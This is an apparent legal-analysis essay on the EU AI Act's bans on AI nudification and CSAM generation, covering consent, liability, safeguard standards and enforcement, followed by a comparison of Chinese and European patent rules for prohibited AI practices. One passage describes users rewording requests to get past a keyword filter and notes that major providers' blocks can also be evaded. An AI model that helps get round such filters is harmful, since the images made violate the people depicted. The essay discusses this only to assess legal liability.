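Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. An AI system may not generate or manipulate such material without the person's explicit consent "for that generation or manipulation". Consent to one picture therefore does not extend to another, so a woman who posed for a nude photograph has not consented to an AI-generated sex scene of herself.

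Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. Consent is irrelevant, and the only exception is for people who have a "without right" defence under national law, such as police officers investigating a crime or testers checking whether a system complies with the ban.

A new paragraph, 1a, limits both points. It forbids a provider to place a system on the market or put it into service in two cases:

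- The system's intended purpose is to produce the prohibited material.
- Such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency, for example, may edit product photographs with an image generator that has weak safeguards, and it is not liable if the generator accidentally produces a nude.

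The legislators explain further limits in recital 12. Point (ba) does not cover nudes of invented adults, cartoons, physically impossible bodies, or partial nudity that leaves the intimate parts hidden. A chatbot that redraws a clothed woman in a bikini therefore stays outside the ban, even if she finds the picture humiliating. Only the person has to look realistic, so a lifelike nude of a politician standing on the moon would count, even if the body looked nothing like the politician's own. Brightening an existing nude or changing its background does not count, because neither edit exposes more of the person.

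Recital 12 also allows doctors to generate images of a patient's intimate parts with the patient's consent and, exceptionally, for diagnosis or treatment when the patient cannot consent, for instance in an emergency. The exception for patients who cannot consent appears only in the recital. Point (ba) requires explicit consent in every case, and a recital cannot amend it. Authorities will probably not fine a hospital for generating such images to treat an unconscious patient, but the legislators should have put the exception in the article.

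### An undressing app, a weak filter and a determined user

A website might offer to remove the clothes from any photograph once the user ticks a box to confirm that the person shown agrees. Its purpose is plain, so an authority would not have to examine its filters. The owner might argue that he intends to produce only consensual images, which point (ba) allows. But under recital 12, the provider of such a system should enable "the reliable collection and demonstration of consent" of the person depicted, and a tick-box records only what the uploader claims. The owner could probably operate legally if the people in the photographs had to prove their identity and approve each image, though few customers would accept that.

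A general image generator is a harder case, because its provider does not intend it to make nudes. Such a generator might refuse any request containing the word "naked" but comply when users describe the same picture in other words. If the same wording works repeatedly, the output is foreseeable and reproducible, and users do not have to modify the software to get it. Other companies' filters check for much more than one word, so this provider would probably have broken the ban. It would have a good defence if the system had produced a single nude that nobody could reproduce. According to Koever, the ban on a general system applies only to the part that generates the forbidden content, so the provider could keep offering the rest. Grok, as it worked in early 2026 when users were making these images, would probably have belonged in this category.

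Suppose a provider has excellent filters, but a determined user gets round them and makes a sexual video of a local councillor. That alone does not put the provider in breach, but once somebody reports the method, the provider must take reasonable steps to block it. Whether the user has broken the ban depends on who he is. A political consultant working for the councillor's opponent is a deployer, so he has broken it even though the system is lawful.

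The ban may not cover a neighbour who uses AI to make an intimate video of a councillor out of a grudge, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. An authority could argue that a video he posts online is no longer purely personal. If that argument fails, the councillor has to rely on other laws. According to recitals 15 and 16, the same conduct may be a crime, and victims keep their rights under national law to protect their image, privacy and dignity.

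Responsibility is more complicated for open models, which anyone can download and change. According to Koever's summary of its position, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned against making developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. It feared that this would cripple independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. The new rules partly address this concern. Someone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the result, which counts as a new system. Under recital 12, a system's release strategy also affects which corrections are considered reasonable, since a developer cannot recall files that thousands of people have copied.

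### A ban based on consent and a ban without a victim

In recital 11, the legislators describe non-consensual intimate material as "sexual violence and abuse", directed in particular at women. They say the systems that make it threaten victims' dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life, can cause lasting psychological harm, and "enable abuse at scale". These reasons all concern a real person, so it makes sense that that person's consent removes the objection. In point (ba), the legislators use dignity to protect the choice of the person depicted, whereas the French judges in the dwarf-tossing case used it to override the performer's choice.

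This justification also explains why so much pornography falls outside the ban. If the legislators had objected to sexual images as degrading in themselves, they would have had no reason to exempt nudes of fictional adults.

Point (bb) needs a different justification, because it covers synthetic images of children who do not exist. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), published by INHOPE, an association of hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material, notes that generative tools can produce such images without any existing photograph of a child. The legislators' main argument is that these systems risk "normalising, amplifying and perpetuating sexual violence against children", which is a prediction about how viewers and society will react. The United States Supreme Court found a similar prediction too remote in 2002, and the recital cites no research to support this one.

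INHOPE makes a more practical argument, that AI-generated material makes it harder to investigate abuse and identify victims. Police who search for a child in a realistic image may be looking for someone who does not exist, while a real child waits for help. This argument has become stronger as the images have improved, and it does not depend on any theory about what viewers will do. Surprisingly, the legislators did not use it in their recitals.

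They did say that systems of this kind pose "a grave risk to human dignity", but not whose dignity they meant. When the child is fictional, it can only be the dignity of children in general. This resembles the argument in France that dwarf-tossing humiliated everyone with dwarfism, not only those who took part. As applied to fictional children, point (bb) is the closest Article 5 comes to a traditional moral ban.

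The legislators' defence of the bans in recital 14 is correspondingly uneven. For intimate images, they can point out that the ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented. For child abuse material, they rely mainly on the safeguard clause and on consistency with existing criminal law. An EU court would probably accept this, because the EU has treated such material as a matter for criminal law since at least 2004, when it adopted the forerunner of the 2011 directive. In June 2026, negotiators also agreed to update the 2011 directive to cover AI systems designed or adapted to produce the material, but the EU has not yet formally adopted the text.

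The legal basis could also be challenged. The regulation relies on Article 114, but its recitals on the two bans refer to protecting people and giving companies clarity about their obligations, and do not mention any obstacle to trade. The challenge would probably fail, as it would against most of the original prohibitions, because nudifier websites sell across the Union and separate national bans would likely divide the market.

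### How reliable a safeguard has to be

The obvious objection to the rule for general image generators is that a provider cannot tell in advance whether its safeguards are good enough. Recital 12 lists many possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse and letting people report it. It does not specify how often these measures must work.

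The article and the recital seem to set different standards. Paragraph 1a requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. The recital treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If users make a million attempts in a month and the filters stop 99.9% of them, a thousand images still get through. The provider could argue that it had sufficiently reduced the likelihood, but the people in those images would be unlikely to consider this reliable prevention.

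Even state-of-the-art safeguards may be poor. OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked or in a sexual act, but Koever notes that users can get round these blocks too. A smaller company might therefore copy these safeguards and still fail the test in the article.

A company fined under this standard could cite the ruling on the two Greek news portals, which requires the law to define an offence before anyone can be punished for it. The argument would be weaker here, because it was unclear whether Greek law applied to the portals at all, while the AI Act describes the forbidden output and states who is responsible for preventing it. There is also a good reason to leave the standard open. A fixed list of filters would soon be out of date, and a provider could install every one while its system still produced nudes.

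An open standard needs official guidance, and the European Commission was slow to provide it. *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission's press release of 2 December, announced draft guidelines on the day the bans took effect. The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Companies had a little over four months after the regulation's publication to adapt their systems, without even a draft to guide them. The Guidelines on the original prohibitions also came late.

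### The first days of the ban

On the morning of 2 December, nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, an investigation by Mantzarlis (2026) for Indicator. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, and more than 38 million worldwide. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the only site that had apparently gone offline was governed by Estonian law. It also says that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned the research. Although these members had campaigned for the ban, anyone can check whether the sites are still accessible by visiting them.

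An accessible site is not necessarily illegal, since it might have effective safeguards. Mantzarlis therefore tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a fictional person. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. The sites' main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent.

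The test did not produce illegal images, because the figure was not an identifiable person. It is still strong evidence that the safeguards are inadequate. A site that reliably obtained consent from the person in the photograph would have had to stop, because nobody could give it. But the audit shows little about enforcement, since no authority could have investigated and closed these sites on the first day.

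Some countries were not ready to begin. Green members of the European Parliament complained that Austria had not yet named a competent authority (Grüne, 2026), and Ireland's AI Office was only five months old. Germany was further ahead. The Bundesnetzagentur had taken on the role in the summer and, Koever reports, received more than 40 new posts for its tasks.

These national authorities will have to deal with most nudifier sites. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built into the largest online platforms, and systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Grok on X is one such system. A small undressing site usually is not, because it relies on someone else's model. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese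 company Alibaba.

The Act's fines may do little to deter the operators of such sites. Small companies face the lower of the two maximum amounts, so a nudifier business with a yearly turnover of EUR 2 million would risk at most 7% of it, or EUR 140,000, if an authority could find its owner and collect the money. An order to withdraw the system from the market would damage the business more, but an authority would also have to enforce that order against operators who are often abroad.

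On 2 December, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, through which people find nudification apps, what they were doing to prevent the apps from spreading. The requests, sent under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, are not accusations. The approach is promising because nudifiers depend on larger businesses. Indicator found that the sites still used services from Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them was advertising on Meta.

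Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the EU to go further and legally require app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members to deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. But these counts combine different kinds of exposure, and only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online.

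Another 22 members had pages on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudifier beside a politician's biography or portrait. The ban may not cover these sites, because someone who links to an AI system does not obviously place it on the market or use it. Shultz and colleagues recommend that the rules cover gateway sites too. The ban also does not address images that already exist. The United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, but EU law sets no fixed deadline.

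Regulators will also need a lawful way to test whether safeguards work on real faces. For child abuse material, recital 13 allows legitimate testing where national law provides a defence. For intimate images, testers need the consent of the people shown. Mantzarlis suggests that authorities either get full access to how nudifiers process uploaded pictures or set up a protected testing scheme with photographs that volunteers donate.

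## Patents on AI inventions that offend morality or break the AI Act

Developers may seek European patents on undressing apps or on software that reads employees' emotions. Examiners would then have to decide whether the AI Act's ban on a practice also rules out a patent. China's patent office has given its examiners more direct instructions on illegal and immoral AI inventions, in a rule that took effect on 1 January 2026.

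### China's examination rule

Article 5(1) of China's Patent Law bars patents on inventions that are contrary to the law or social morality, or that harm the public interest. Xu (2026), in *Analysing China’s stricter examination standards for AI-related patent applications*, explains that examiners used to interpret "contrary to the law" narrowly. They mostly asked whether a product or manufacturing method was itself a crime or led directly to one, and so refused patents on counterfeiting money, gambling machines and methods of forging documents. They treated human cloning as immoral, and products that might disable people as contrary to the public interest.

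China's patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), applied the article to AI in an order amending its Guidelines for examiners, *国家知识产权局关于修改《专利审查指南》的决定* (2025). The new section 6.1.1 covers applications that contain algorithms or business methods. Examiners must refuse a patent if the way a system collects data, manages data labels, sets rules or makes recommendations breaks the law, offends social morality or harms the public interest. These four activities are examples, so examiners can object to others.

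CNIPA had already revised its rules on AI and algorithms in 2019 and 2023, but those revisions covered ordinary patent questions, such as whether an algorithm can be an invention. National Law Review's *CNIPA November 2025 Press Conference* (2025) quotes Jiang Tong, a senior official, as saying that the ethical review should guide AI towards "intelligent good".

The rule also applies to applications already pending when it took effect, according to *中国『専利審査指南』の改正要点の解説* (崔 and 党, 2026), a presentation by two partners of a Beijing patent firm. They add that examiners may now check the description of the invention as well as the claims. An applicant therefore cannot avoid the rule by leaving the offending part out of the claims. The European Patent Office decided the same in the WARF embryo case.

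### A mattress shop that recognises its customers

CNIPA illustrated the rule with two hypothetical patent applications, which China IP Law Update's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* translates into English. One is for a system that helps to sell mattresses in a shopping centre. A camera beside the mattresses films customers, and facial recognition software identifies them. A server then analyses the data to find each customer's "true preferences" so that the shop can target its marketing.

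CNIPA refused this application as illegal under China's Personal Information Protection Law. Under that law, cameras and identification equipment in public places must be necessary for public safety, and their operators must put up prominent signs. Operators may use the images only for public safety unless a person separately consents to another use. CNIPA found that selling mattresses has nothing to do with public safety, that the system clearly collected the data without customers' knowledge, and that the application did not show the collection was lawful.

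The claim does not require secrecy, so a shop could use the same system with a sign at the door and a consent form for customers to sign. CNIPA inferred secrecy from the aim of discovering what customers really like, and counted it against the application that it did not mention consent. In effect, the applicant has to show that the system can operate legally.

Xu therefore advises applicants to explain in the description, rather than the claims, how the system asks people for consent and records their answer. This would probably have saved the mattress application. It would help shoppers less, because describing a consent form in a patent does not oblige any shop to use one.

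The refusal is also hard to reconcile with Rule 10 of the Patent Law's implementing regulations, under which an invention is not illegal merely because the law prohibits its exploitation. Companies can patent military weapons in China, for example, even though the law restricts who may make and sell them. TRIPS, which binds China as a WTO member, sets a similar limit. CNIPA could answer that the mattress system is illegal in itself because it works by identifying people covertly, but this answer depends on the secrecy that CNIPA read into the application.

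The example goes well beyond the earlier practice that Xu describes, because using a customer's face for marketing without permission breaches data protection law but is not necessarily a crime. Other regulations could now matter in the same way. 崔 and 党 cite China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which forbid unreasonable price differences based on a consumer's habits, and give the example of a service that charges existing customers more than new ones. An applicant for a patent on such a pricing system should expect an objection.

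### A car that chooses whom to hit

The other official example is a method of building an emergency model for driverless cars. The developer collects records of past driving, including speeds, distances and the movements of obstacles. When the obstacles are pedestrians, the records include their sex and age. The developer then trains a model on the routes that vehicles took when they could not avoid an obstacle. In a similar emergency, the model determines which route the driverless car takes and therefore whom the car hits.

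CNIPA refused this application as contrary to social morality, without citing a statute. It reasoned that human life has "equal value and dignity, regardless of age or gender", so choosing victims on these grounds contradicts the public's belief that all lives are equal. It added that such a model would reinforce prejudice, make people worry about their safety when travelling, and damage trust in technology and the social order.

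Dignity here means equal worth, the sense in which the EU Court of Justice used it against Hungary's law on content for minors. The pedestrians have not agreed to anything, so their consent cannot be raised against a dignity objection, as the performer's was in the dwarf-tossing case.

CNIPA offered no evidence of what the public believes. CNIPA is probably right that people would reject a car programmed to hit men rather than women, or the reverse. They may be less united about age, since many would want a driver to spare a child rather than an adult. CNIPA also did not consider whether the model would save lives overall, so in this example it treated the principle as categorical.

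The claim does not specify whom the car should protect. The model would learn this from past driving, along with any prejudices the drivers had. The developer might reply that age helps the car predict how people will move, because a small child is more likely to run into the road. An application limited to that use would have a good chance of success because the car would no longer rank people's lives.

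Xu argues that examiners should also refuse a hospital system that recommends less effective drugs to patients who seem unable to pay, and facial recognition that labels people as suspects because of their skin colour, since both are discriminatory. But Xu considers it acceptable to label someone a suspect after analysing the movements of their facial muscles and comparing them with a database, because the label then has a technical basis. The EU's legislators would have been less confident, because they doubted that software can reliably read emotions from faces. A technical method can also produce unfair labels if it works worse for some groups than for others.

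Nobody appears to have reported a real refusal or court ruling under section 6.1.1 so far. A Chinese rejection that made the news in July 2026 was unrelated to morality. Tse (2026), in *In the News*, reports that CNIPA rejected a request to re-examine an application for a method of preparing metal alloy samples because AI content was not admissible in the request. The lack of cases is unsurprising because examination in China takes 15.5 months on average, by 崔 and 党's figure, so CNIPA will decide most applications filed under the new rule in 2027 or later.

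### The argument that prohibited practices remain patentable in Europe

Andreas Engel and David Faber (2025) conclude in *Die Patentfähigkeit verbotener Praktiken im KI-Bereich* that Article 5 of the AI Act does not impose a blanket ban on patenting the practices it prohibits. Engel is a legal scholar at Heidelberg University, and Faber is at a German patent law firm. They explain their reasoning in English in a guest post, *The patentability of prohibited practices in the field of AI*.

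They accept that the two laws are related, because the values in recital 28 of the AI Act also underlie ordre public and morality in Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention. But under the proviso in Article 53(a), a legal prohibition alone is not enough to refuse a patent, so an examiner cannot rely only on Article 5 of the AI Act.

This is correct, but an opponent can still use the ban as evidence of what Europeans consider wrong, as the board in the Harvard mouse case used laws on animal experiments. Article 5 is better evidence than most laws because its drafters explained which values they were protecting.

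Engel and Faber argue mainly that most of the prohibitions have exceptions, either in the article itself or in the recitals, so somebody can exploit the invention lawfully. This suggests that doing so is not always immoral. The exceptions also show that the invention can be useful, which counts in the applicant's favour if the Office weighs benefits against harms.

The argument works well for inventions with several uses. Police may use live facial recognition to look for a kidnapped child, so a better recognition system is hard to call immoral in itself. The argument works less well if the application describes only a forbidden use. Suppose a company applies to patent software that sets call-centre employees' bonuses by how cheerful their voices sound. The exception for medical and safety reasons does not cover this software, because it has neither purpose. The company could still point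 out that it may sell the software outside the EU, including in Turkey, which belongs to the European Patent Convention.

The Office also might not weigh benefits against harms at all, because outside animal cases the Guidelines direct examiners to the abhorrence test. The call-centre company's software would probably pass that test. Many people would dislike it, but the EU allows companies to use emotion recognition on customers, so it is hard to argue that the public would find a patent on the software inconceivable.

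### Face scraping and the exception for research

The ban on building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping is the hardest case for Engel and Faber because it has no exceptions of its own. They rely instead on the AI Act's general exclusions for research and development, which they say can cover activities that count as commercial exploitation under patent law. For example, a company could develop and test a scraping system without breaking the Act.

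This is the weakest part of the argument. A company seeks a patent mainly to earn money from a finished product, and the AI Act's exclusion for testing ends when the product reaches the market. In Brüstle, a research purpose did not make the use of embryos patentable. That ruling concerned an express exclusion from patents, so it does not settle the matter for AI, but it shows that a research exception may do little to help a patent applicant.

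Engel and Faber regard the AI Act's exclusion for military systems as a gap in the Act and give it no weight. They can consistently treat the Act's exclusion for research differently, because the legislators excluded research to encourage innovation, whereas leaving defence to the member states does not imply approval of every military use.

A developer of scraping technology has better arguments than one based on research. A faster way of finding faces on websites could also serve purposes that the ban does not prohibit, such as training an image generator, so an applicant who claimed only that method would probably succeed. A claim to a database of everybody's faces would be more open to objection. But the legislators objected mainly to mass surveillance, so the Office would still have to decide whether a serious threat to privacy also offends morality.

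Engel and Faber want examiners to consider each application separately, because much depends on the particular invention, and to look at the intended use as the application objectively discloses it. They expect applicants to add disclaimers that exclude the prohibited uses. Such disclaimers would be more convincing for AI inventions than in the human-pig chimera case, where the university did not know how to prevent the result it would have had to exclude. A supplier of emotion recognition software can exclude workplaces and still have a product that works.

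Finally, Engel and Faber argue that the AI Act already enforces its own values, so patent law need not. In practice this is largely true, because a company facing the Act's highest fines will hardly notice the loss of a patent. But they also say the purpose of Article 53(a) is to keep the authorities from officially protecting inventions that violate fundamental principles. If so, another authority's power to fine the inventor makes no difference.

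### Testing the argument against the embryo and chimera cases

Engel and Faber rely on the principles that exclusions should be read narrowly and an invention's benefits weighed, which the Office's boards have not always followed. In WARF, the Enlarged Board refused to consider the medical value of stem cells because the legislators had listed uses of embryos as unpatentable. WARF does not defeat Engel and Faber's argument, because that list is part of patent law and contains no AI practices. Article 5 restricts what people may do with AI but does not settle whether AI inventions can be patented.

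The chimera decision, T 1553/22, is a more serious problem. The board declined to assume that the ban should be read narrowly or to weigh the invention's benefits, and it relied on the legislators' purpose to extend the ban to an invention they had not listed. Another board could reason the same way about AI. It might conclude from recital 28 of the AI Act that manipulative systems offend human dignity, and refuse a patent on one however useful it was.

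Two differences make this less likely. The board in the chimera case could rely on the Biotech Directive because all the Convention's member states had adopted its rules for European patents. They have not adopted the AI Act's rules in this way, and several, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland, are outside the EU, so the Act is weaker evidence of a norm shared across Europe. The board also had a list of biotechnological examples to extend, and there is no such list for AI.

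Considering the purpose of a ban can also help the applicant. The EU banned emotion recognition at work because employees cannot easily refuse it. That reason does not apply to a voluntary study of how audiences react to a film, so a board that considered it would have no ground to refuse a patent on software for such studies.

### An undressing app at the patent office

The EU banned undressing apps after Engel and Faber published their article. A company might apply for a European patent on an app that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. By their reasoning, the ban alone would not determine whether the patent must be refused, because the AI Act allows such an image if the person shown has explicitly consented to it. The examiner would have to look at what the application describes.

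If the patent application describes a user who uploads a picture of a colleague without her knowledge, the company should lose, because the Office refuses patents when the application presents abuse as the invention. The abhorrence test would give the same result, since few people would defend a patent on what the legislators call "sexual violence and abuse".

More probably, the application would refer only to "an image of a person". The company could then compare its app to a copying machine, which remains patentable although a forger might misuse it. The comparison is poor because most people who use a copying machine don't want to forge banknotes, whereas an undressing app has only one function, which is lawful only if the person in the image has agreed, and that person may know nothing about it. The company is closer to the university in the chimera case, because a customer who uploads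 a stranger's photograph is using the app as its maker intended.

The company would have a much better case if its claims required the person in the photograph to prove their identity and approve each image. The law allows adults to make sexual pictures of themselves, so it is hard to see which European norm a patent on this version would offend.

The date of the application could matter too, as it did in the Harvard case. A company that applied in 2023 might argue that the EU had not yet condemned undressing apps. The examiner could reply that the 2026 ban only confirmed an older norm against sexual abuse, and the examiner's view seems the better one.

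The ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material shows why an exception alone cannot make an invention patentable. Police officers and safety testers may have a lawful reason to use such a system, but almost everyone would still find a patent on a system built to generate this material abhorrent. Engel and Faber can account for this case only through their requirement to examine each application, not through their argument from exceptions.

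### How far the two systems differ

In the mattress example, CNIPA treated a breach of data protection law as enough to refuse a patent, but the European Patent Office would need to find that exploiting the invention offends ordre public or morality. The mattress system would probably not fall under Article 5 of the AI Act, because it is used by a shop rather than the police and mattress preferences are not a sensitive characteristic. It might well breach EU data protection law, but customers could consent to it, so a European examiner would have little reason to raise a moral objection. The examiner would be more likely to object that a marketing method is not a technical invention.

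The AI Act does not list cars that choose their victims either. A European examiner would have to use the general clause, and could cite the Charter's ban on discrimination by sex and age as evidence of a shared norm. The applicant would reply that people disagree about whom a car should save. The examiner could use CNIPA's reasoning as an argument, but not as evidence of European morality.

China would probably be stricter about an undressing app. Producing pornography for profit is a crime there even if the person shown consents, so a consent check that might save the European patent application would not help in China.

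China's approach gives applicants clearer instructions and lets the patent office act before a product reaches the market. But it also requires examiners to judge whether a system complies with data protection law, often before anyone has built it. The European board in the herbicide case left such assessments to regulators, who can inspect the product and change their minds. An applicant whom CNIPA has refused cannot easily recover the patent if the law is later relaxed, because the published application may have already disclosed the invention.
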